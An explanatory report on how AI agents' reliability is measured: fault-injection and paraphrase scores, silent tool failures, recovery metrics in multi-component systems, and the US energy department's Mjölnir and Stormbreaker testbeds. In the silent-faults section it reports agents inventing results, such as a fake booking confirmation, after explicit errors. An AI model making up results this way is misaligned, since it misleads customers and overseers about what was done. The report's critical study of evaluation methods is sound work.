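Even generalised accuracy applies only to tasks similar to those in the set. Twenty invented office tasks aren't a random sample of what a company's customers will ask for, and no statistical model can correct for that.

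### Fifteen models with faults and paraphrases

Rabanser and colleagues ran a larger test with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Besides the 26 airline tasks, they used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires agents to browse the web and read files. GAIA has no database to inspect, so the success check compares the agent's short answer with the correct one.

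Every model attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then tested it on five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o to imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In a third test, they injected faults with a probability of 0.2, and in a fourth they changed the format of the data, for instance by renaming fields. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it. The score for faults is the robustness ratio from their general definition:

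R_fault = min(accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, 1)

The score for paraphrases has the same form. The table summarises the figures on the Princeton project's website, whose *Benchmark* pages list 15 agents for GAIA and 13 for the corrected airline tasks.

| | GAIA | Airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Range of fault scores | 0.62–1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Agents with a fault score of at least 0.95 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 13 |
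| Range of paraphrase scores | 0.66–1.00 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Agents with a paraphrase score of at least 0.95 | 2 of 15 | 6 of 13 |

Most agents performed almost as well with broken tools, but many did considerably worse when requests were paraphrased. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive. They suggest that paraphrases did more harm on GAIA than in the airline tasks because an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question can run a completely different web search. In the airline tasks, the small set of tools limits how far an agent can go wrong.

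Some of the paraphrases probably weren't equivalent to the originals. In a published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one paraphrase names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other paraphrases may have lost a detail the agent needed. The described filtering removed only formatting errors and paraphrases shorter than ten characters, so having people check a sample would have made the result more convincing.

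The testbed also had unplanned faults. Before the final version, Princeton researchers found that agents could read GAIA's correct answers in a file or look them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing software component had also made every task with an Excel file fail. The researchers fixed these problems and updated the results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a similar bug. When a model wrote several tool calls at once, its testbed ran only the first but kept all of them in the record, so the model went on as if the others had run. Without a fix, some of the resulting failures would have counted against the model.

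### How many faults reached the agents

The high scores under fault injection may mean that agents handle failures well, or that the injected faults were easy to handle. Random, independent faults are usually easy because the agent only has to try again. Suppose a task takes ten calls and each attempt at a call has a 20% chance of failing. Without retries, the agent has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of completing the task. With up to three attempts per call, a call fails only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. The agent's chance of completing the task rises to 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%. A simple loop in the scaffold can make these retries without involving the model.

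In the test by Rabanser and colleagues, the agents met far fewer faults than the figure of 0.2 suggests. The appendix applies this probability to each call that goes through the wrapper. According to the pseudocode there, the wrapper then makes up to three recovery attempts itself, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a fault only if all three fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

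If the experiment followed the pseudocode, only about 2% of calls reached the agent as faults. (The accompanying text describes the retries as the agent's own, but in the pseudocode they happen before the agent sees anything.)

This makes it hard to get a low score. An agent that abandoned the task at its first visible fault would still complete 0.979¹⁰, or 81%, of the ten-call tasks it could otherwise solve, and 90% of the five-call ones. On short tasks, a score of 0.95 could therefore reflect either good recovery or very few chances to fail. Reporting how many faults each agent saw and how many it recovered from would distinguish the two. Gupta's wrapper passes its faults straight to the agent, and he does report these counts for visible errors.

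Real faults are also less independent than injected ones. If a booking service is down for an hour in 20% of cases, an agent that needs it straight away succeeds in at most 80% of its tasks, however often it retries. When the service is down, the agent has to find another way to book, wait, or tell the customer that it can't finish. A tester can model this by choosing once per task whether a service is down, instead of once per call.

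### How a ratio can flatter a weak agent

In the GAIA results, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of the questions correctly and had a perfect fault score of 1.00, while the agent at the top of the table answered 68.5% correctly and scored 0.99. A buyer comparing only fault scores would slightly prefer the less accurate agent.

Weak agents can do well on this measure because they mostly solve short tasks, which give faults fewer chances to occur. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that if the fault rate applies to each step, tasks with more steps are more likely to meet a fault. For example, suppose two agents can't recover from any fault, and each call fails with a probability of 0.2. Agent A can solve 20 tasks of two calls each, and Agent B can solve those 20 plus 60 more of ten calls each.

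| | Solved without faults | Solved with faults | R_fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 13 | 0.64 |
| Agent B | 80 | 19 | 0.24 |

Agent B solves more tasks than agent A with or without faults, but its ratio is much lower. The two agents are equally bad at recovery, and their ratios differ only because B solved harder tasks. A fairer comparison would use only the 20 tasks that both can solve, where each agent's ratio is 0.64.

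The ratio is also less precise for weak agents. An agent with 12.9% accuracy on GAIA answers about 21 questions correctly, so losing one of them changes the ratio by nearly 0.05. For an agent that answers 131 questions correctly, losing one changes it by less than 0.01.

### Silent faults

An agent can tell that something went wrong when a call times out, but truncated or incorrect data may look normal. In Rabanser and colleagues' appendix, 90% of the faults are explicit errors and only 5% are incomplete or truncated replies. Since 2% of calls reach the agent as faults, it sees about one such reply in 950 calls, so the high scores they report are almost no evidence of how well agents handle this kind of failure.

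*When Tools Fail* (2026) directly tests how well agents recover from tool failures, using a benchmark called ToolMaze. Each fault is either explicit or silent, and either temporary or permanent. Recovery rates were 37.15% lower for silent faults than for explicit errors, because agents trusted the corrupted data. This is better evidence about recovery than a score near 1.00 from a test with few visible faults. However, ToolMaze's tasks are computer-generated workflows, and real services are less orderly.

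A fair test has to give the agent a way to discover the error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* changes a number by 20% to 60%, or removes an item from a list, and leaves the format intact. A flight that costs 300 might appear to cost 420, and nobody could tell from the reply alone that the price was wrong. Later calls return the right value, so an agent that checks again can find the mistake. One of ToolMaze's settings corrupts every call to a tool, so repeating the call doesn't help. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* adds an intermediate case in which the first two calls return wrong results, so an agent that checks only once may see two bad replies in a row.

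An agent could guard against many silent faults by making every call twice, but this would double its tool use. The habit would raise its score in a test full of silent faults, but it would mostly waste money in a service where they affect one call in 100,000, except perhaps before a large payment. Testers therefore need to count calls as well as successes, and to run the same agent without faults to see how many unnecessary calls it makes. *ToolMisuseBench* sets explicit budgets partly for this reason.

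Checks of the final database also miss a difference between failures. One agent may tell the customer that it couldn't book the flight, and another may invent a confirmation number. The database is the same in both cases, but the second customer wrongly believes the flight is booked. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that agents sometimes made up results even after receiving an explicit error message. To catch this, a tester has to compare the agent's final message with the database. Measuring recovery time also requires a timestamped log.

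## Measuring recovery in multi-part AI systems

Many AI products consist of several programs that pass work to one another. In a company's help assistant, for example, one program may search the company's documents and another may write an answer from the results. If the search breaks, the assistant gives bad answers until somebody notices and repairs the search. Testers who scored the assistant only before the failure and after the repair would miss those answers, so they have to record performance throughout.

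### Four measures of one outage

Engineers plot this record as a curve of performance over time. Many call it a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve", since the curve usually shows performance, not resilience.

Suppose the help assistant normally answers 90% of questions correctly. At 10:00 a faulty update to the document search cuts this to 50%. The staff notice at 10:40. At 11:00 they start restoring the old version, one server at a time, and accuracy climbs steadily back to 90% at 11:20. Four figures describe the outage:

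- Depth of loss is the largest gap between normal and actual performance: 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points.
- Time to detection runs from the start of the failure until somebody notices: 40 minutes.
- Time to recovery runs from the start of the failure until performance is back to normal: 80 minutes. Some testers start this clock at detection, which would give 40 minutes.
- The area between normal and actual performance is the total loss over time. The assistant loses 40 points for 60 minutes and then an average of 20 points for 20 minutes, so the area is 40 × 60 + 20 × 20 = 2,800 point-minutes.

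At ten questions a minute, the area corresponds to 280 extra wrong answers. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, write it as an integral from the start of the disruption, t₁, to full recovery, t₂:

loss = ∫ [normal performance − actual performance] dt

They also divide the area under the actual curve by the area under the normal one. For this outage the ratio is 4,400 ÷ 7,200, or 0.61. An outage that lowers the curve by 10 points for 280 minutes also produces 280 extra wrong answers, but its ratio is 0.89 because the same loss is spread over a longer period. Testers should therefore compare ratios only over equal lengths of time.

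Time to recovery can depend heavily on the last small part of the repair. If the assistant stays one point below normal until 18:00 because the staff forgot a few documents, its recovery time rises from 80 minutes to eight hours, but the area rises only from 2,800 to about 3,200. Power companies have the same problem. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) found that the time to full restoration varied too much in North American grid data to be a good statistic, and recommended alternatives such as the time to 95% restoration.

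It can also be hard to tell when recovery begins. Strzoda and colleagues trained programs to identify the stages of an outage in simulated wireless networks. They scored the programs with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect program. The best programs scored above 98% on normal operation and on disruption, but only 74.3% on recovery. The best estimates of the area were still within 1% on average, so the area is probably a more reliable measure than the length of any one stage.

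### How 150 incidents became 23 types of failure

A compound AI system, like the help assistant, is made of several interacting components. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 reports of failures in such systems, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and have either affected users or triggered a call to an engineer.

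Two researchers independently noted where each failure began, how it spread and how long it took to detect. They then grouped similar cases into 23 types in five categories:

| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | The search index is out of date |
| Generation | 31 | The model invents an answer from irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | One slow service holds up the others |
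| Orchestration | 28 | The coordinating program retries forever |
| Integration | 24 | Two components encode text differently |

The two researchers agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. A third researcher might well have defined different types.

In 34% of the incidents, the failure grew as it passed from one component to the next, which engineers call a cascade. For instance, when a tool responds slowly, the coordinating program keeps each unfinished request in memory, which blocks other requests. In 8 of 10 such incidents, one slow tool cut the whole system's output by 60–80% within minutes.

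In about half of the incidents (51%), the system passed its automatic health checks while producing wrong output. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new text-comparison model, but queries still went through the old one. The search kept returning documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones for nine days, until a user complained.

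The area measure can be used to roughly estimate the total loss from such failures. In another of Paul and Nandy's examples, an assistant's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for eleven days. If the fall was sudden, the loss was 0.23 × 11 ≈ 2.5, about the same as if the assistant had been completely down for three days.

### The six-component testbed

Paul and Nandy then built a question-answering system so that they could break it on purpose. A router directs each question, a retriever finds documents, and a reranker puts the most relevant first. A language model writes the answer, a tool executor can call four outside services, and an orchestrator coordinates the other five. They used two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

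The researchers used one fault scenario for each of the 23 types of failure. In one, they secretly swapped the retriever's text-comparison model, and in another they added delays in steps of 200 milliseconds. They ran each scenario 100 times with each protection and 100 times without it. They measured how many components the failure reached (cascade depth), the time to detection, the share of simultaneous requests affected (blast radius) and the repair time.

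| Protection | How it works | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | After 5 failures in 30 seconds, sends a prepared reply instead of waiting for the component | Components reached: 3.8 → 0.4 | Prepared replies for 30 seconds |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory and request limits | Requests affected: 78% → 28% | 18% more peak memory |
| Quality gate | Checks that documents are relevant and that the answer agrees with them | Caught 73% of silent failures | 120 ms per request |
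| Semantic validator | Checks that correctly formatted output also makes sense | Caught 81% of such errors | 80–150 ms |
| Typed interface | Rejects data of the wrong type | 92% fewer integration failures | 5–15 ms per connection |

With three or more protections, the average repair time fell by 71%, from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes. This comparison probably overstates their benefit. As Paul and Nandy acknowledge, the unprotected system had only unstructured monitoring, and many companies would at least have made it retry failed calls after increasingly long pauses.

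Faster repair also makes little difference when detection is slow. If detection takes 4.2 days, saving 20 minutes on the repair shortens the whole incident by about 0.3%. Quality gates could help much more by detecting failures early, but the main results don't include detection times, even though the researchers measured them. The results also don't include how often the gates stopped good answers.

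### Whether past incidents cover new ones

Testers have good reason to base the faults they inject on real incidents. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and found gaps between the faults that testers could inject and the failures that occurred in real systems. It attributes these gaps partly to tool designers making too little use of studies of real failures.

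But a protection designed around past incidents will tend to do well against copies of them. Paul and Nandy's quality gate rejects documents if their average similarity to the question is below 0.62. In the nine-day incident, the similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, so the gate would catch another failure like it. A fault that lowered the similarity only to 0.65 would get through. The testbed also has only one scenario for each type of failure, even though out-of-date indexes alone caused 16 of the 150 incidents, presumably in several different ways.

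The collection leaves out failures that nobody noticed or explained. Silent failures are especially likely to be missing, so their true share may be higher than 51%.

Statisticians estimate how often a new type will turn up by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations, a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If three of the 23 types had occurred only once, about 3 in 150 future incidents, or 2%, would be of a new type. This assumes that future incidents come from similar systems, which is doubtful when developers keep changing how they build those systems. The estimate also depends on how broadly the researchers define a type, since merging rare types leaves fewer that occur only once.

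*Do we practice what we preach?* (Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte, 2024) makes a more general objection to tests based on a single event. A performance curve records how a system handled that event, but the paper treats resilience as the capacity to handle surprises. If a dike holds during a flood, for example, the flood doesn't test the pumps behind it. The paper recommends combining curves from many disruptions. Paul and Nandy's 23 scenarios partly do this, but a better test of how a system handles surprises would be to design its protections using only 2024 incidents and then inject faults based on 2025 incidents.

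### A printing testbed with seven hazards

Aerosol jet printers make electronic circuits by spraying a mist of conductive ink. In *FAIR*, Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues (2025) built a testbed around a classifier that uses a printer's sensor readings to predict whether a circuit's electrical resistance will be acceptable. They simulated five printers using data from 95 real circuits, including gas flows and the position and vibration of the nozzle. The classifiers ran on five small computers and a central server.

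Only the 95 original circuits had measured resistances. For the simulated data, the correct answers came from slightly altered copies of a trained model. The testbed can therefore show how hazards affect the classifier's agreement with those models, but it provides less evidence about real circuits.

The researchers varied seven hazards:

- Data: failed sensors, noise, a shift in the input data, and an imbalance between good and bad circuits.
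- Classifiers: some give the same answer for every circuit.
- Network: failed computers and overloaded connections.

Noise had two levels and each of the others had three, which makes 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 combinations.

In one demonstration, bad data from printer 1 pushed the classifier's F1 score below the acceptable level of 0.75. The system switched to data from printer 5, the most similar printer, and the failure ended after 665 seconds, with the score at 82% of its earlier level. But the classifier was then using healthy data from printer 5, so its score was poor evidence about the circuits that printer 1 was still making.

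Some of the recovery measures are also flawed. Zeng and colleagues define "recovery efficiency" as repair time divided by the total length of the failure, and treat a higher value as better. This rewards slower repairs: if detection takes 10 minutes, increasing the repair time from 10 minutes to 90 raises the efficiency from 0.5 to 0.9. They couldn't calculate the measure in their demonstration because the testbed recorded a score only when a task finished, about every six minutes, so the failure and its detection appeared simultaneous. In a second demonstration, they reported an average score of 0.759 during the failure, which is impossible if the failure consisted of scores below 0.75.

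### Finding causes despite outliers

In *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System*, Wang, Jin and Kang (2025) analysed 14,901 observations from this testbed to estimate how much each hazard changed the F1 score and the time the classifier needed. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so an observation ten times as far from the prediction counts a hundred times as much. A few extreme runs can therefore distort all the estimates.

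Their method, DPD-Lasso, makes a first estimate and then gives each observation a weight that depends on its error, e:

weight ∝ exp(−αe² ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ is the typical size of the errors, and α controls how strongly the method discounts outliers. With α = 1, an observation one σ from the prediction gets 61% of the weight of a perfect fit, and one three σ away gets 1%. The program estimates the effects again with these weights and repeats this until the estimates stabilize. A penalty also sets the effects of unhelpful factors to zero.

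Across 100 random splits of the data, the method predicted both outcomes better than two alternatives, one of them also resistant to outliers. But the published testbed results are prediction errors, not estimates of each hazard's effect, so they don't show which hazard did the most harm.

Discounting outliers is also risky in a study of resilience, because the abnormal runs may be the failures that matter most. Suppose a hazard usually lowers a system's score by 2 points, but lowers it by 60 in one run out of 20. The average loss is 4.9 points, while a method that ignores the extreme runs would report about 2. The lower figure is a fair description of a typical run, but a factory operator also needs to know about the 60-point loss.

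### The failures that Wang and colleagues removed

Wang and colleagues left out computer and communication failures, explaining that any non-zero level of either stopped the system completely. Only 162 of the 1,458 combinations have neither, so eight of every nine planned scenarios included at least one of these failures.

There is a practical reason to leave them out, since a task that never finishes has no F1 score. But the omission greatly narrows any claim about resilience, because the remaining results cover only how well the system classifies circuits while it is running, not how often it stops or how long it takes to restart. Wang and colleagues still conclude that their method measured the effects of hazards in all three layers of the system, even though they had removed both hazards from the network layer.

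Suppose two systems normally score 90, and one computer in each fails for two hours. The first system scores zero until the computer is repaired, losing 90 × 120 = 10,800 point-minutes. The second moves the work to another computer within six minutes and loses only 540. If the analyst deletes every unfinished task, the two systems look equally good.

Zeng and colleagues designed their system, like the second one, to have the central server give a failed computer's task to another computer. They don't demonstrate this, however, and Wang and colleagues removed the relevant data, so neither paper shows whether the system can keep working after losing one in five computers.

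The analysis could have kept these failures by first recording whether each task finished, and then measuring the accuracy and speed of those that did. An unfinished task still took longer than the time allowed. Reliability engineers call such a time "censored" and have standard methods for including it.

### Recovery by retraining

Restarting a computer or restoring an old index brings back the system that existed before the failure. Retraining produces a different system, which may handle the same problem better next time. Pan and colleagues include an example of this kind of adaptation in their reliability review, an experiment by Zakaria Faddi and others with an image classifier. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe its steps:

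1. Train the classifier on 50,000 small photographs until it reaches a set accuracy, such as 70%.
2. Use FGSM and PGD to alter pictures from another 10,000.
3. Test the classifier on a mixture of clean and altered pictures and count its mistakes.
4. Retrain it on that mixture, then repeat the attack, for example for 30 rounds.

Accuracy fell under the first attacks, then recovered and improved with retraining. The researchers modelled accuracy in each round, r(t), as the previous round's accuracy plus a change:

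r(t) = r(t − 1) + Δr(t)

The change in accuracy in each round depends on harmful factors, such as the strength of the attack, and helpful ones, such as retraining. For example, if an attack lowers accuracy by 9 points and retraining raises it by 6, accuracy falls by 3 points in that round. The model can estimate how much retraining is needed to offset a given attack, but only for attacks like those in the data.

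The recovery may be partly an effect of the test. If every round uses the same 10,000 pictures, the classifier is tested on pictures it was trained on and may have memorised them. The attack strengths are also odd, since they range from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 an attacker can already turn any picture a uniform grey. High accuracy against the strongest attacks would suggest that the classifier had learned to recognise traces of the attack program. To rule out both explanations, a tester would need pictures and attack methods that the retraining never used.

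The experiment also measures recovery in rounds, which can't be converted into minutes or days of outage. The researchers knew which pictures they had altered and had the correct label for each. A company under attack would first have to notice the falling accuracy, then collect and label the altered pictures before retraining. Pan and colleagues recommend treating any such update as a repair that creates a new version of the system, and retesting it, because retraining can damage abilities the old version had.

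## Mjölnir and Stormbreaker, shared testbeds for the energy sector

Retesting an AI system after every update takes staff and equipment that many power companies don't have. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that large US utilities can try out several AI tools in their own testbeds or with research institutions. Small utilities often buy finished products and can't get the supplier to change them.

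The US Department of Energy introduced two shared testbeds in 2026 that could help. Its cybersecurity office, CESER, developed both with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Mjölnir, launched in April, tests models against attacks. Stormbreaker, released in July, extends Mjölnir to language models and agents that work with power systems and operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers).

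### Who can use them

Users of Mjölnir upload a model and run adversarial tests on it, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs during a failure or after a compromise. Users can also compare models to see which is most robust and by how much. The announcement names no specific attacks, but its description would fit evasion and oracle attacks, which Dioptra's users also study.

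Mjölnir is meant for utilities, grid operators, suppliers, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations". As with Dioptra, suppliers can test their own models and buyers can test models before choosing one. A grid operator may also want to know whether an attack on a demand forecast could cause a blackout. Testing the model alone can't answer that, because the outcome also depends on what the operator's staff and other software do with a bad forecast.

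Stormbreaker is intended for much the same users, and it can include the tools and surroundings that a test of the model alone leaves out. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) invites organisations to email AI-FORTS, the department's research programme on AI and energy security. Operators can use Stormbreaker to find out how well AI helps defenders and how much it could help an attacker.

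Neither announcement includes test results, and neither does ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*, a later summary of AI-FORTS, so for now outsiders can judge the two testbeds only by their design. The summary does mention 95% accuracy at detecting and locating cyber threats, but that figure is for a separate detection tool from Sandia National Laboratories.

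### Configuration transfer

The Department of Energy lists six things that affect a test of an agent: the model, its system instructions, the user's prompt, guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the target environment. An ordinary benchmark compares models without varying the other five. In configuration transfer, the tester changes one or more of those five and measures the effect in a controlled experiment.

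Three options for each of the six factors give 3⁶ = 729 configurations. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents on 44 tasks, running each task five times in each configuration it covered. At that rate, 729 configurations would take 160,380 runs. The plan with the fewest runs starts from a baseline and changes one factor at a time, which takes 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 configurations and 2,860 runs.

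Changing one factor at a time works if each change has the same effect whatever the other settings are. Often the effect depends on those settings, which statisticians call an interaction. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested combinations of five scaffold components on questions that require several facts. The scores below measure how closely an agent's words match the correct answer, where 1 is perfect.

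| | Tools only | Tools and self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (small model) | 0.284 | 0.212 |
| Llama 70B (large model) | 0.369 | 0.441 |

Asking the agent to review its own work lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised the large model's by the same amount. A tester who started with the small model and tools only would see a gain of 0.085 from switching to the large model and a loss of 0.072 from adding self-review. Adding both changes to the starting score predicts 0.297 for the large model with self-review, but the actual score was 0.441. Averaging the effect of self-review across the two models would be just as misleading, because the opposite effects cancel to zero.

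The size of this interaction is uncertain because Liu ran the large model only once in each configuration, on 100 questions. The small model lost an average of 0.040 from self-review over ten runs.

Two improvements can also overlap, so that using both helps no more than using one. Li and colleagues gave agents written guidance on each office service, a list of ten general rules, or both. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the guidance alone raised the success rate by 47 percentage points, the rules alone by 54, and both together by 50. To save money, the researchers tested several of the more expensive models only with both additions and with neither. For those models, we can measure the total gain but can't tell whether one addition would have been enough.

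### Fractional designs

A fractional design tests only some of the configurations, chosen so that every option appears equally often with every option of each other factor. For six factors with three options each, as few as 18 configurations can give the average effect of every option. Each average is taken over six configurations, so chance affects it less than in the one-at-a-time plan, where each option other than the baseline appears in only one configuration.

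Estimating interactions between pairs of factors requires many more configurations. Six factors make 15 pairs, and each pair adds four unknown numbers, or 60 in total. With the 12 average effects and the baseline, the tester has 73 numbers to estimate and needs at least 73 configurations.

A smaller design can mistake an interaction for the effect of something else. Suppose an agent scores 60 when its instructions match its tools and 40 when they don't, and the prompt makes no difference. With two options for each factor, there are eight configurations. The tester runs this balanced half:

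| Instructions | Tools | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Detailed | 60 |
| New | Old | Plain | 40 |
| Old | New | Plain | 40 |
| New | New | Detailed | 60 |

The detailed prompt seems to add 20 points, because the tester happened to use it whenever the instructions matched the tools. The new instructions and new tools seem to have no effect. Running the other four configurations would expose the mistake.

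Testing a larger fraction of the configurations is safer. With six factors at two levels each, a well-chosen 32 of the 64 configurations can separate all the average effects and pairwise interactions, as long as interactions among four or more factors are negligible.

Liu's experiment suggests that a small fraction can be good enough for rough predictions. A statistical model with only a baseline and five average effects explained 92% of the variation among the small model's 32 scores. Adding interactions between pairs made it worse at predicting configurations left out of the calculation. But much of that success probably comes from the obvious difference between agents with tools, which averaged 0.204, and agents without them, which averaged 0.043. Choosing the best agent among those with tools is harder.

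Chance also makes the choice harder. One scaffold with four components had the third-highest score in Liu's first set of runs, at 0.254. Over ten runs it averaged 0.170, the lowest of the 11 configurations in Liu's table of repeated tests. The more configurations a tester tries, the more likely the top scorer was partly lucky. Stormbreaker's users could reasonably run a small fraction of the configurations first, then test every combination of the two or three factors that seem to matter, and then repeat the leading configurations.

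The department hasn't specified an experimental design for Stormbreaker. A related project, STAISYS, will include statistical evaluations of experiments at scale, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*. STAISYS researchers plan to put AI into emulated energy systems and simulate attacks on them.

### Limit discovery

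Stormbreaker's other method makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), an unrelated benchmark, has a task that would suit this method. An agent searches for pairs of simultaneous equipment failures that would overload a standard test grid, and can run only a limited number of checks on its candidates. The grid has 46 lines and transformers, so there are 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible groups of three. A tester could make the task harder by moving from pairs to groups of three or by allowing fewer checks, but should change only one at a time.

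The simplest procedure is to run each level once and stop at the first failure. Because agents' results vary between runs, this can give very different limits for the same agent. Here is an invented example with six levels:

| Level | Chance of success | Chance that the test stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 80% | 17% |
| 4 | 60% | 27% |
| 5 | 30% | 29% |
| 6 | 10% | 11% |

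The test has about a one-in-three chance of stopping by level 3, even though the agent succeeds there 80% of the time. It also has a 12% chance of getting past level 5, where the agent usually fails. A better definition of the limit is the hardest level at which the agent succeeds in, say, 80% of runs, with each level run many times. Even 20 runs leave a standard error of about 9 percentage points at that success rate.

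If there are many levels, the tester can start in the middle and halve the remaining range after each result. This finds the limit among 31 levels in five steps. However, one unlucky result near the start sends the search into the wrong half. The method also assumes that success never improves as the task gets harder. An agent might fail with 20 alarms because it reads them one by one, then succeed with 200 because it writes a program to sort them. A few extra tests above the apparent limit would reveal this.

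The limit also depends on the configuration. If a new tool helps only on hard tasks, testing it on an easy task will show no benefit. Measuring the limit in all 13 configurations of the one-at-a-time plan would take 1,300 runs, with five steps per configuration and 20 runs per step.

Defenders and attackers need different difficulty limits. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 30% of independent runs. A defender who needs it to succeed five times in a row has a 0.2% chance, while an attacker who needs only one success in five tries has an 83% chance. A difficulty level that is far too hard for reliable defence can therefore be well within an attacker's reach.

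### What sharing a testbed requires

A supplier that uploads its model to Mjölnir has to trust the laboratory with valuable property, and the announcement gives no rules on who can see the model or its results. Many utilities can't upload the models they use, because only their suppliers have direct access to those models. The small utilities that would benefit most from a shared testbed therefore need their suppliers' help to take part. Suppliers could keep the model on their own servers and let the testbed send it questions, but then they would see the test questions.

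Comparisons are fair only when the settings match. *PowerAgentBench-SS* ran three models on local computers and one through OpenAI's interface, a difference that can affect results. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in particle physics, treats the model's provider as a separate factor because providers may add instructions or handle long inputs differently. It does the same for the scaffold, which isn't on the Department of Energy's list of six. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved nearly twice as many tasks in one scaffold as in another.

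Whether every supplier should use the same scaffold depends on what the buyer wants to compare. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends a shared scaffold for comparing models, but lets suppliers bring their own for comparing complete systems. A utility that builds its own agent needs to compare models, while one that buys a finished product needs to compare complete systems. A shared testbed could offer both comparisons, as long as it keeps their scores separate.

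The scenarios have to resemble the sector's work, but utilities keep their operational data confidential. For *PowerBench*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore generated data for an imaginary power system with 761 devices, two years of hourly readings and 24,939 documents. They derived the readings and documents from a common chain of dependencies, so that an agent can combine evidence from several sources. The best model got 74.2% of the tasks right. Synthetic data let suppliers and utilities use the same test without revealing anything about a real grid, but someone with access to real data still has to check that the imaginary grid behaves like a real one.

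Suppliers may also tune their products to the testbed. They can do this without seeing the tasks if they get a score for each model they submit. If a supplier submitted 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 70%, and the testbed ran each on 100 tasks, the best version would score nearly 79% on average by chance alone. The testbed's operators can limit submissions and retest the winner on new tasks, or keep the test data hidden, as NIST does in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Stormbreaker's changing scenarios might make tuning harder, but only if suppliers can't predict the changes.

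### Idaho's full-scale grid

Idaho National Laboratory, another Department of Energy laboratory, can test AI with real electrical equipment. Its test grid handles up to 138 kilovolts and lets researchers see how AI-enhanced controls affect full-scale equipment, according to Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*. TAIGR (Testing for AI Grid Resilience) is a voluntary initiative that brings together utilities, suppliers, regulators and researchers. At its first workshop, in 2025, many suppliers acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI tools.

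After the workshop, the laboratory and its industry partners started AMARANTH, a Department of Energy-funded project on the safety and resilience of grid AI. When Huffman described the work in August 2025, TAIGR's working groups had not yet developed their test procedures. TAIGR is modelled on CyTRICS, a federal programme that looks for vulnerabilities in industrial control systems.

A physical grid can reveal errors in timing or equipment behaviour that a simulation leaves out, but nobody could run 160,380 tests on it. Testers could use a software testbed such as Stormbreaker to find the few configurations that matter most, then try those on Idaho's grid. If the two sets of results agreed, that would also be evidence that Stormbreaker's results hold outside the software.

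Idaho National Laboratory already publishes test results for other equipment. *INL leads testing of next-generation power lines* (2026) reports that the laboratory put more than 50 evaluations of new power-line conductors on a public website in May 2026. Those evaluations follow established standards. Publishing results for AI is riskier because a list of successful attacks on a named product could help an attacker. The laboratories could still publish their methods and the range of scores, which would let outsiders check the tests without learning how to attack a particular utility.

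### What the Action Plan called for

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, recommends that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) invest in "AI testbeds for piloting AI systems in secure, real-world settings". The recommendation appears under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" (full text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Researchers would use the testbeds to develop prototypes and bring them to market.

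Mjölnir fits that description only loosely, because its users attack models to measure their weaknesses. The recommendation names agriculture, transportation and healthcare as example sectors for testbeds, but not energy. The list isn't exhaustive, and a separate recommendation on national AI standards does name energy. FedScoop linked Mjölnir to energy companies' efforts to comply with the plan, but the call for testbeds is addressed to federal agencies and places no requirements on utilities.

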